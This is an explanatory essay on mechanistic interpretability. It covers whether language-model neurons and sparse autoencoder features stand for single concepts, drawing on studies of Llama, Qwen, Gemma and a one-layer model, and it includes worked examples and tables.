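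The figure covers only cases where a neuron contributes two concepts at once. It leaves out neurons that promote one concept at their positive pole and another at their negative pole, as well as neurons whose single vector has different effects in different contexts. The figure also depends on judging which concepts are unrelated, which is a problem on the input side too. That judgement may be easier here, since a short list of promoted words is simpler to assess than a large set of assorted passages.

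A low rate of double vectors also does not mean that the other vectors each carry one clear concept, because a vector can contain things the lens cannot express. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, most of a model's features lie outside the space the lens reads, and readings from roughly the first third of a model are noisy and largely uninterpretable. A model also tracks things such as a word's part of speech or the length of a line in characters. A neuron that promoted "Paris" and also adjusted the character count might appear to have only one effect. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* calls the lens an imperfect approximation, though promising for practical use.

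If a rate of 1% applied to neurons rather than sampled cases, around 4,600 of Llama-3.1-8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons would still have double vectors. The finding is good evidence about a neuron picked at random, but much weaker evidence about one that a researcher picked because it looked strange.

### The "John" neuron

The neuron that promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Shone and Dunlap report that only its negative activations occur with the gate open, meaning that its input term is negative when its gate term is large and positive. The neuron then subtracts its output vector, which raises the score of "John". Someone who applied the lens to the output vector without checking the sign would see words that the neuron makes less likely when it fires.

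The two prompts are about unrelated subjects, computer security and the New Testament, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the same next word. The prompts therefore belong together if we group them by the neuron's effect rather than by subject.

This example favours the argument from a fixed vector about as much as any could, because the neuron is near the end of the model. Only three or four of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers can act on what it adds, and most of its effect probably goes straight into the score for the next token. A neuron halfway through the model would have about 16 layers after it. If that neuron added "John" to the stream, later layers might use it to retrieve facts about fishermen in one prompt and about password files in the other.

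"John" also may not be a single concept. The program and the evangelist share only a name, just as the two kinds of bank share only a word. A shared name is enough for choosing the next token, since the model has to produce the same token in both cases. But the same vector would be ambiguous as a record of who or what the text is about.

One could check this by switching the neuron off in each prompt and comparing how the scores of all tokens change, not only the score of "John". If the two lists of changes are nearly proportional, the neuron has one effect. If "Luke" and "Matthew" also shift in the Gospel prompt, while the names of other hacking tools shift in the password prompt, the neuron has a shared effect on "John" and a different additional effect in each context.

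### How later layers read the vector

Once a neuron has added its vector, every later layer reads a stream that contains it. If the layers used different coordinates, the same vector might mean one thing in layer 12 and another in layer 20. Several earlier studies suggested that representations change from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap set out to answer this objection to studying neurons, among others.

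Researchers tested whether a neuron's output has the same effect at different layers by moving it to other layers. If the layers share their coordinates, a vector that has a certain effect when a neuron adds it at layer 10 should have roughly the same effect when added at layer 20. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and they describe neurons as writing in an approximately fixed basis.

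The result is in slight tension with the reason for having a J-lens, which is that the logit lens fails in earlier layers. At the final layer, $J_\ell$ changes nothing and the J-lens reduces to the logit lens. If a vector had exactly the same effect at every layer, the logit lens would therefore decode it correctly at every layer. The two findings are compatible if a vector's effect is only approximately stable across layers and least stable in the early ones. Neurons' output vectors may also be more stable than the rest of what the residual stream contains.

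Moving a vector between layers doesn't show whether it has the same effect on later layers in every context. With gated neurons, the effect can easily vary. Suppose a vector from an early neuron raises a later neuron's input term by 1 and leaves its gate term unchanged. If the rest of the stream sets the gate term to 3, the later neuron's activation rises by about 2.9. If it sets the gate term to −5, the activation falls by about 0.03. Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer, so a fixed vector has less effect when the rest of the stream is large.

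A unit has more than one function when its vector helps to produce one result in some contexts and an unrelated result in others, as with the cat and car units. If only the size of its effect varies, the unit may still have a single function, just as a fire alarm is still a fire alarm when the building is empty and it has no effect.

Tigges and colleagues found signs of this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced how earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and how later ones use its output, and concluded that neurons have a few computational roles, which differ in how the neuron interacts with other components. Most neurons have only one role, or one that far outweighs the rest, but some are, in their words, "genuinely polysemantic". This is compatible with Shone and Dunlap's figure of 1%. A vector can contain one concept and still take part in several computations.

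### Whether the strength of firing separates concepts

Even though the vector is fixed, later layers could still distinguish a neuron's concepts if the neuron fired weakly for one and strongly for another.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, looked for such differences in BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. Their concepts were the labels of five collections of text, such as the four subjects of news stories in AG-News and the 14 topics in DBPedia-14. For each concept they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a unit's activation, and assigned the concept the range

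$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

The activations for each concept followed a roughly bell-shaped curve. In one unit of the Llama model, texts with activations near the middle of the technology range were about microprocessors, while those near the upper end mixed technology with business, such as a story about subscription plans for wireless internet.

Their "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden state that each layer passes on, not hidden units of MLP blocks. In a transformer, these are coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes have no special significance, so mixed responses are expected. Their criterion for polysemanticity is also loose. They rank units by average absolute activation for each concept and count a unit as polysemantic if it ranks near the top for more than one. A unit with a large value on every text would qualify even though it doesn't distinguish between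 any of the concepts.

Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as limited, but their figures vary widely. The table gives the share of comparisons between two concepts in which the activations overlapped by less than 25%, followed by the share in which they overlapped by more than 75%.

| | DBPedia-14 | AG-News | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86%, 4% | 52%, 13% | 56%, 12% |
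| GPT-2 | 67%, 9% | 23%, 24% | 22%, 26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27%, 24% | 18%, 28% | 4%, 42% |

The ranges are well separated in BERT but poorly separated in Llama. BERT and GPT-2 had received extra training on these labels, and the main experiments intervened in the second-to-last layer, where a classifier's classes are likely to be separated. Llama had no such training, so its results are a better guide to an ordinary language model. In Llama, heavy overlap was about ten times as common as light overlap on the emotions data. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges still partly overlap and that their method can't fully separate the concepts.

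Ranges this wide overlap even when the averages differ clearly. If the activations for two concepts follow bell curves of equal width with means two standard deviations apart, about 69% of one concept's activations fall inside the other's range.

To test the ranges, the researchers zeroed the chosen units either entirely or only when their activations fell within the range for a target concept. For GPT-2 on AG-News, both methods cut accuracy on the target concept by 85 points or more. Accuracy on the other concepts fell by about 16 points when they zeroed whole units and by 6 when they zeroed only the range. For Llama on the same data, accuracy on the other concepts fell by 66 points with whole units and still fell by 48 with ranges.

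Strength of firing therefore carries some information about the concept, though less in the model without special training. Haider and colleagues have shown that a researcher can partly sort concepts by strength, but not that the model does. Zeroing a range mostly affects texts whose activations lie in it, so it would spare the other concepts to some extent even if later layers treated every level of activation alike. The effects of Hewitt's steering vectors changed with the vectors' strength, but this shows only that later layers can use strength in this way.

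### Four combinations of input and output

A neuron's effect, like its inputs, can be single or mixed. An effect is mixed here if the neuron's output vector contains two unrelated concepts, or if later layers use that vector in unrelated ways. For a gated neuron, this classification applies to each pole separately.

| Inputs | Effect | Example | One functional category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Single | An enrichment neuron that detects one concept and adds more of it | Yes |
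| Mixed | Single | The "John" neuron | Yes, for choosing the next word |
| Single | Mixed | An imaginary neuron that fires at the word "jaguar" and promotes words about both cats and cars | No, though its inputs form a category |
| Mixed | Mixed | The imaginary neuron read by separate cat and car units | No |

The "jaguar" neuron is the opposite of the "John" neuron. It would pass the shared-property test, since one word predicts when it fires. But its output would still serve two purposes, and a model might well benefit from promoting both sets of words until the context made clear which jaguar was meant. Calling the neuron a "jaguar detector" would be accurate but give little idea of what it did in a particular sentence.

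The language neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean is harder to classify. Its model has only one layer, so no later layer can reinterpret the neuron's output vector, which goes almost directly into the scores for the next token. If the vector promotes a token common in all four kinds of text, such as a particular punctuation mark, the neuron belongs with "John". If it promotes a mix of tokens, each suited to a different kind of text, then the neuron's effect is as mixed as its inputs, and whenever it fires for Korean it also slightly promotes tokens suited to citations. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the neuron's output weights rather than collecting more inputs that activate it.

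A single effect also provides a standard for error. If the "John" neuron's function is to promote "John" where that word fits, then firing before "Peter" is an error, even if it happens reliably, and doesn't add a second category.

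## How many neurons in trained networks are mixed

Estimates of the share of neurons that are mixed range from a few per cent to nearly all. Some of this spread comes from differences between the models, which have changed a good deal since 2023. More probably comes from whether researchers counted whole neurons or single poles, included all activations or only the strongest, and looked at the text that makes a neuron fire or the computations it takes part in.

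### Early counts

In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing, which measures how many neurons it takes to detect a concept. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, applied the same method to newer models. They collected tokens that did and did not belong to a concept, such as a part of speech or a kind of LaTeX code, and measured how far each neuron $j$ separated the two groups on average:

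$$d_j = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[a_j \mid \text{concept}] - \mathbb{E}[a_j \mid \text{no concept}]\,\right|$$

They then trained a simple classifier on the $k$ neurons with the largest differences. If the classifier does almost as well with one neuron as with 64, that neuron tracks the concept closely. If the classifier keeps improving as $k$ grows, the information is spread across several neurons.

A neuron can track a concept and still respond to many other things. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) probed for 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons chosen for these phrases scored 0.988 on average, meaning text with the phrase produced a higher activation than text without it about 98.8% of the time. Yet the text that activated these neurons most strongly almost never contained the phrase. Both results can hold because each phrase is rare. If a phrase occurs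 once in 100,000 tokens and 1.2% of other tokens produce higher activations, about 1,200 other tokens outrank each occurrence.

Two other projects from 2023 scored neurons by how well they could be described. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which, as Cammarata explains, meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The other project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, used language models to describe neurons automatically and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

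Both figures show how few neurons people could describe with the tools of the time, not how many neurons are polysemantic. A neuron can score 0 because it mixes several concepts or because the rater didn't recognise its one concept. For example, a rater who read only the text before each token could easily miss a neuron that fires wherever "John" would fit next. The figures helped persuade researchers to look for other units.

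### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) approaches the question through the model's behaviour. If concepts were scattered over thousands of neurons, explaining even a simple behaviour should take a great many neurons but far fewer sparse autoencoder features.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. Some sentences put a distracting noun in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers measured $m$, the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one. For each neuron they then calculated

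$$\left(a(x) - a(x')\right) \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where $x$ is the original sentence and $x'$ is the same sentence with the number of the subject changed. The first factor is the change in the neuron's activation between the two sentences, and the second is the effect of a small change in that activation on the verb scores. To calculate the second factor they used RelP, a method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that hold for the particular input.

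They kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit, fixed all the others at their average activations, and checked whether the model still chose the right verb. Their measure of this, faithfulness, is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

where "none" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. If the full model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the circuit by 3.8, and the model with every neuron fixed by 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, fixing the circuit's neurons and leaving the rest alone. A complete circuit should then leave almost no preference for the right verb.

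About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse, partly because researchers had used the MLP block's output, which is in the residual stream's coordinates, instead of the neurons. Switching to the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and using RelP eliminated the remaining difference in size.

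This is good evidence that a model can concentrate a behaviour in a few neurons. But a small circuit can consist entirely of mixed neurons. One of the 200 neurons might respond both to plural subjects and to Korean text, but because all the test sentences follow four English templates, it would seem to respond only to plural subjects. Arora and colleagues also found small sets of neurons for single steps in a longer inference, such as the step from a city to its state, and those neurons could be mixed too.

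### An audit of neuron poles

The 2026 dispute centres on a figure from Cammarata's preliminary audit of a much larger model, Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, and many of these also have minor jobs related to it. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In fairly small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

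The estimate doesn't count poles with two unrelated jobs separately, so any that exist are presumably among those not yet understood. "One main job" is a looser criterion than "responds to one concept", because it allows for the additional, related responses that Cammarata attributes to recursive generalisation.

Counting poles instead of neurons can greatly change the share found to have one job, even for the same network. If 90% of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then 81% of neurons have one job at each pole. Many of those neurons would still have two jobs overall, because the job at one pole can differ from the job at the other.

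Shabalin and Piotrowski explain why the two poles of a gated neuron can differ so much. Write $g$ for the gate term and $u$ for the input term. When $g$ is large and positive, Swish barely changes it, so the activation is close to the product:

$$gu = \frac{(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2}{4}$$

A strongly positive activation therefore requires a large sum $g + u$, and a strongly negative one requires a large difference $g - u$. In effect, the positive pole detects the direction $w_{\text{gate}} + w_{\text{in}}$ and the negative pole detects $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{in}}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that these directions are approximately perpendicular, and they treat each neuron as two features.

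The sign of the activations can't explain the median score of 0 in the one-layer model, because its ReLU neurons have no negative activations. The score is also hard to reconcile with Cammarata's view. His experiments with image models led him to think that a network with too few neurons covers broader concepts instead of combining unrelated ones. If so, the one-layer model's 512 neurons should have been broad but understandable. Either the rater missed categories that better tools would find, or small language models mix unrelated things. Repeating the audit on the old model would help to decide which is true.

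### Thresholds and the size of a concept

Cammarata himself warns against relying on the exact percentages. They depend on the layer, on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as "one thing", for example whether closely related idioms in two languages are one or two. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. The Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period.

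A hypothetical neuron modelled on the Titanic one shows how much these choices matter. Suppose it activates on the following numbers of tokens.

| Activations counted | The Titanic | Other sea voyages | Steam engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| Above 4 | 298 | 162 | 40 |
| Above 1 | 398 | 1,062 | 1,040 |

We can call the neuron monosemantic if one concept covers at least 90% of the tokens that activate it above a chosen threshold. With the same weights, the result depends on the threshold and on how broad a concept we allow. At a threshold of 8, the neuron is clearly monosemantic, and its concept is the Titanic. At a threshold of 4, the Titanic covers only 60% of the tokens, so the neuron is polysemantic unless we count all sea voyages as one concept, which covers 92%. At a threshold of 1, sea voyages cover only 58%, and the neuron is monosemantic only if we accept a concept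 as broad as "travel and machinery of the steam age".

Shabalin and Piotrowski found this effect of the threshold in Gemma 3 4B. They compared neurons with the features of a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate an MLP layer using a few active features at a time, and tested how well a judge could tell the examples for different units apart. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. Some transcoder features closely matched individual neurons but typically fired only about a third as often, in a subset of the same contexts, so the transcoder had in effect learned versions of those neurons with a higher threshold.

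Choosing the threshold by percentile is also a problem because subjects differ in how often they appear. If a neuron's subject appears on one token in 10,000, more than 99% of the activations above its 97th percentile must fall on other text, while a neuron whose subject appears on one token in ten could easily pass the same test. Cammarata is therefore wary of applying one standard to all neurons and prefers to examine each neuron's own range of activations.

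In Gemma 3 4B, features that matched single neurons made up almost none of the transcoders' activations in early layers, but over half from the middle of the model onwards. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons in early layers may be more polysemantic, but note that the early-layer result depends on how the transcoder was trained.

Measuring which activations the model relies on gives a principled way to choose a threshold, but there is no similar way to choose how broad a concept should be. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the concepts are classes such as mammals and polysemantic if they are species. Cammarata thinks little depends on this choice, and that the reason two things share a neuron matters much more.

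### Neurons sorted by their circuits

Tigges and colleagues, whose November 2026 paper is a companion to Cammarata's essay, avoid some of this difficulty by counting a neuron's computational roles instead of the subjects it responds to. They use Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small blocks, called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token, and one more, the shared expert, runs on every token.

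To find out which activations matter, they first kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, rose by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2, the model's typical probability for the correct next token would have fallen from about 13.5% to 12.8%. This supports concentrating on strong activations, at least for ordinary prediction, though an average can hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues separately discuss restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which arise when the gate and input terms are both negative. Those activations are always weak, like the ones that revealed the "again" neuron in OLMo.

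They define a subcircuit as the earlier neurons that drive a firing and the later ones that use its output, and they grouped similar subcircuits into modes. If later units used the cat-and-car neuron as the imaginary cat and car units do, its firings would fall into two modes, one with the fur neuron and the cat unit and the other with the wheel neuron and the car unit. Subject matter is secondary in this method, so texts about different things can belong to one mode.

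In the majority of neurons, a single mode had all or nearly all of the causal influence. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's 90%. A mode also differs slightly from a job, because the clustering is based on what drives a neuron as well as what it affects. The "John" neuron could therefore have two modes, one for password crackers and one for the Gospels, even if its effect is the same in both. Shone and Dunlap, who found two unrelated concepts in about 1% of cases or fewer, counted output vectors, which would not separate these two modes.

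One neuron in the paper's appendix has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for "Tornado". The words share an ending, and Colorado does have tornadoes, so either the spelling or an association could explain the pairing. A list of the neuron's strongest examples might well show only Colorado. Weighted by how often each mode occurs, the neuron is almost monosemantic, but explaining its activity in a weather report requires knowing about the rare mode.

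Any procedure that sorts firings into groups will find groups, so the result needs a comparison. As a baseline, Tigges and colleagues used random directions in activation space, which combine many neurons in arbitrary proportions. If these directions also tended to have one dominant mode, the pattern would come from the clustering method rather than the neurons. This is a real risk because random directions in InceptionV1 often seemed interpretable.

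They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a judge model told activating passages from random text with 95% accuracy, but in ordinary use, where activating passages may be rare, most of the passages it accepts could still be wrong. If the neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000 and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of random passages, then out of 100,000 passages it would correctly accept 95 and wrongly accept about 5,000. Fewer than 2% of the accepted passages would activate the neuron.

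Random text also contains few close cases, such as passages about Utah, so the description "the western United States" might do nearly as well as "Colorado" on this test. If tornadoes accounted for 2% of the neuron's firings, and half the test passages activated it, a description that omitted tornadoes would lose only one percentage point.

The simulation test is more demanding because a description has to indicate roughly where and how strongly the neuron fires, not just which passages are relevant. The researchers ablated a neuron and measured the damage to the model's predictions. They then replaced the neuron's activations with values that a model predicted for each token from the written description. In the range of strong activations, this achieved 73% of the maximum repair possible with such a replacement. A description that lists several modes could still pass, so a high score doesn't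 show that a neuron stands for one category.

Tigges and colleagues accept this. They argue only that a neuron's important firings have a small set of functions that a short description can cover, not that every neuron means one thing.

### More neurons for every token

All the sparsity figures in their paper come from one model. inneratom-ai repeated the ablation on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense models, in which every neuron runs on every token. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons had to be kept for loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

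In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
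| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These numbers measure how many neurons have to be interpreted on each token, not how many are mixed. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if each stood for a single concept. The numbers do affect which activations a count of mixed neurons has to cover. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their activations. If the largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons on each token, many of the activations it needs probably lie outside those extremes, in the range where Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons harder to interpret. A label based on the strongest activations would then leave out much of what the neuron does.

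The study also questions the figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched, so all its neurons stayed on. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%. The figures imply that this expert has about 512 neurons:

$$\frac{320 + 512}{4096 + 512} \approx 18\%$$

Part of the increase comes from protecting the shared expert whether or not its neurons were strong. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, only 12% of them were needed to stay within the same limit. That is about 1.5 times the original figure, but the model is still sparser than any of the dense Gemma 3 models.

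Expert neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sends them. In two of these models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, and the result may not hold there.

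The same doubt applies to the sparse probing by Herbst and colleagues. They compared 12 models on 58 concepts and found that a single expert neuron often detected a concept almost perfectly when single neurons in dense models detected it poorly. The difference was larger in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts on each token. But they tested each expert only on the tokens it received. They also took the best result from any layer and any expert. A mixture-of-experts model has many more candidates, so a high score by luck is more likely.

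Whether the router's help should count depends on whether the claim is about what a neuron responds to in the running model or what its weights detect. If an expert receives only computer code, one of its neurons might be able to respond to both brackets and Korean but never receive any Korean. "Brackets" would then correctly describe the neuron's responses in the running model, but not everything its weights detect. Cammarata reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models seem roughly similar. If that holds up, it would suggest that the router isn't the main reason for his 90%.

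inneratom-ai invited Goodfire's researchers to point out any mistakes, but no reply from them appears under the post.

### Unusual text

A neuron that looks clean because of the text it normally receives may not stay clean on other text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire's two papers, testingthewaters (2026) asks what prompts and documents the results came from. People study a model's internals partly to anticipate problems in untried situations, so an explanation should predict behaviour there better than reading the prompt would. testingthewaters suggests testing the methods on gibberish, odd tokens known to make models malfunction, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

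The objection isn't evidence that neurons are mixed on such text, but if they were, a count based on ordinary documents could easily miss it. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one token in 1,000, and one of its modes occurs on one token in a billion. A corpus of 10 billion tokens would contain about 10 million strong firings, only ten of them in the rare mode. A random sample of 1,000 firings would have about a 0.1% chance of including one of those ten. Writing new text to activate the neuron is of limited help, because the writer starts from a description of the modes already found. But someone who happens on the right kind of prompt can trigger the rare mode every time.

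## Whether patterns across many neurons stand for single categories

All of these counts depend on the assumption that a single neuron could stand for a category. On an older view, a neuron is one coordinate of a pattern, and the pattern carries the meaning. Madrid, New York and Beijing all lie near the fortieth parallel, but we don't look for a category that unites them, because a latitude identifies a place only together with a longitude. If neurons work like this, the cat-and-car neuron looks mixed because researchers have read one coordinate without the others.

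### Two ambiguous neurons

Hinton held this view in early work that Barez and colleagues date to 1986. In the same year, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky distinguished a neural description of a network, which lists the activation of each unit, from a conceptual description, which lists how strongly each meaningful pattern is present. In a purely linear network, one can translate either description into the other without changing the form of the equations. A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately breaks this equivalence and also makes the neurons of an MLP layer a privileged basis.

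Suppose that one neuron, $n_1$, responds to cats and cars, and another, $n_2$, responds to cats and teapots.

| Object in the picture | $n_1$ | $n_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 0 |
| Teapot | 0 | 1 |
| None of these | 0 | 0 |

Each neuron is ambiguous alone, but the pair is not. Later units can recover all three categories:

$$\text{cat} = \text{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 - 1), \quad \text{car} = \text{ReLU}(n_1 - n_2), \quad \text{teapot} = \text{ReLU}(n_2 - n_1)$$

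This works as long as each picture contains only one of the objects. A car next to a teapot also sets both neurons to 1, so the cat unit fires when there is no cat. The scheme therefore depends on the objects rarely occurring together, the same condition that favours superposition.

Neuroscientists call the corresponding property of brain cells mixed selectivity. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Many cells responded to combinations of an object and a stage or type of task, and were hard to label individually. But because these combinations were varied, a simple readout of the whole population could make many distinctions. The variety decreased when the monkeys made mistakes.

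A small example shows why mixing can help. Let $x$ and $y$ be 1 when two lights are on and 0 when they are off, and suppose an animal must act when exactly one light is on. No weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ can exceed a threshold in just those cases. The threshold can't be negative, because the sum is 0 with both lights off, and if each light alone takes the sum above the threshold, both together take it higher still. Adding a cell that computes $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ solves the problem, because

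$$x + y - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$$

is 1 when exactly one light is on and 0 otherwise. The extra cell responds to a combination, and the decision needs it. This is a good reason not to treat every mixed response as a defect, though it applies only where the inputs bear on the same decision.

However, a pattern across neurons does not necessarily stand for a single category. Any direction $d$ in activation space picks out the inputs for which $a(x) \cdot d$ exceeds some threshold, just as any neuron does, and a layer has far more directions than neurons. The view therefore requires a way to find the patterns that do stand for single categories.

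### How a sparse autoencoder looks for patterns

A sparse autoencoder searches for them using only a large sample of a layer's activations. For each activation vector $x$, an encoder computes a list of feature activations $f$, and a decoder uses the list to rebuild the vector:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b) + c), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

The encoder weights $W_e$, the constants $b$ and $c$ and the directions $d_i$ all come from training. Each $d_i$ is a pattern across the layer's neurons, and $f_i$ measures how strongly it is present. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises

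$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where the first term measures the error in the rebuilt vector and the second penalises activity. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but as Barez and colleagues explain, that number gives training no slope to follow. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise training could shrink the activations and lengthen the directions to match, lowering the penalty without making the list any sparser.

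As a side effect, the penalty makes features come out too weak. If a single feature accounts for an activation vector at strength $s$, the loss is $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = s - \lambda/2$, or at $f = 0$ if $s$ is less than $\lambda/2$. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ strongest features for each input.

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and this choice can determine what counts as a category. In the example with cats, cars and teapots, a dictionary with the two directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) represents a cat as a car plus a teapot, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the researcher adds the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, a single feature with activation 1.41 can represent a cat, at a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries rebuild every pattern exactly, but only the larger one has a feature for cats. It would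 also represent a car next to a teapot as a cat, because that representation has the lower penalty.

### Learned features compared with neurons

Bricken and colleagues made the founding comparison between features and neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of their one-layer language model, and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096. The human rater who gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 gave the median feature 12. In a separate test, a language model read a description of what activated a feature or neuron and predicted which tokens that feature or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

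Their feature for Arabic script shows that a pattern across neurons can respond mainly to one category even when no single neuron does. At least 27 neurons contribute substantially to the feature's direction, and the three largest contributions are negative. The researchers searched for Arabic in the 20 examples that most activated each neuron and found only one example across all the neurons. But Arabic made up 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

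They also trained a second transformer from a different random start and looked there for the closest match to each feature. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. If each network had grouped its inputs arbitrarily, the features would have been unlikely to match this well.

Later work raises doubts about whether a dictionary can ever list everything. In the July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah discussed a dictionary of 13 million features from a version of Claude. It had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the model also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, so there were probably at least a hundred times as many features, most too rare to find. This assumes that each place has its own feature, but a model may not need one for each place,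 just as it does not need a separate neuron for each fact.

The features also depend on the autoencoder's random initialization. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train several autoencoders on the same data, often fewer than half the features recur, although common and semantically clear ones tend to be stable. This is consistent with the earlier matches between transformers, since a median correlation of 0.72 still leaves many features without a close counterpart.

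### Features that split

As a dictionary grows, one feature often divides into several. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 512 features had a single feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 features.

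Feature splitting might mean that the smaller dictionary merged finer categories in the network. Bricken and colleagues suggested that an unlimited dictionary might reveal an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries merge features that point in similar directions. The finer features sometimes have different effects. A feature for "the" in mathematical writing promotes general words such as "denominator", while a finer one for "the" in writing about machine learning promotes "dataset".

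Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries approach such an ideal set, which would be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature in it could be broken down further. They added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If a feature made the rebuilt activations more accurate, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. In GPT-2, a dictionary of 1,536 features contained 657 with no close match in a dictionary of 768, including one for "make sure", so the smaller dictionary was missing features and not just representing them less precisely.

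Larger dictionaries had the opposite problem, in that many of their features combined simpler ones. To show this, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features, treating each direction as an activation vector. This second autoencoder represented a feature for Albert Einstein as a sum of features for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words that start with "E". Given such a list, a language model picked the matching feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

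Compounds appear because the sparsity penalty favours having fewer features active at once. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. In a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, each object activates only one. Training may therefore produce a "blue square" feature even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

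A compound feature can still stand for one category. Everything in the category "blue square" is both blue and square, and every "famous German scientist" has all three properties, whereas an input only has to be one or the other to count as "cat or car". The second autoencoder also explained only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists could be in the part it didn't explain. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that there is a single correct list of features, but it doesn't show that the features on any given list are mixed.

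### Features with holes

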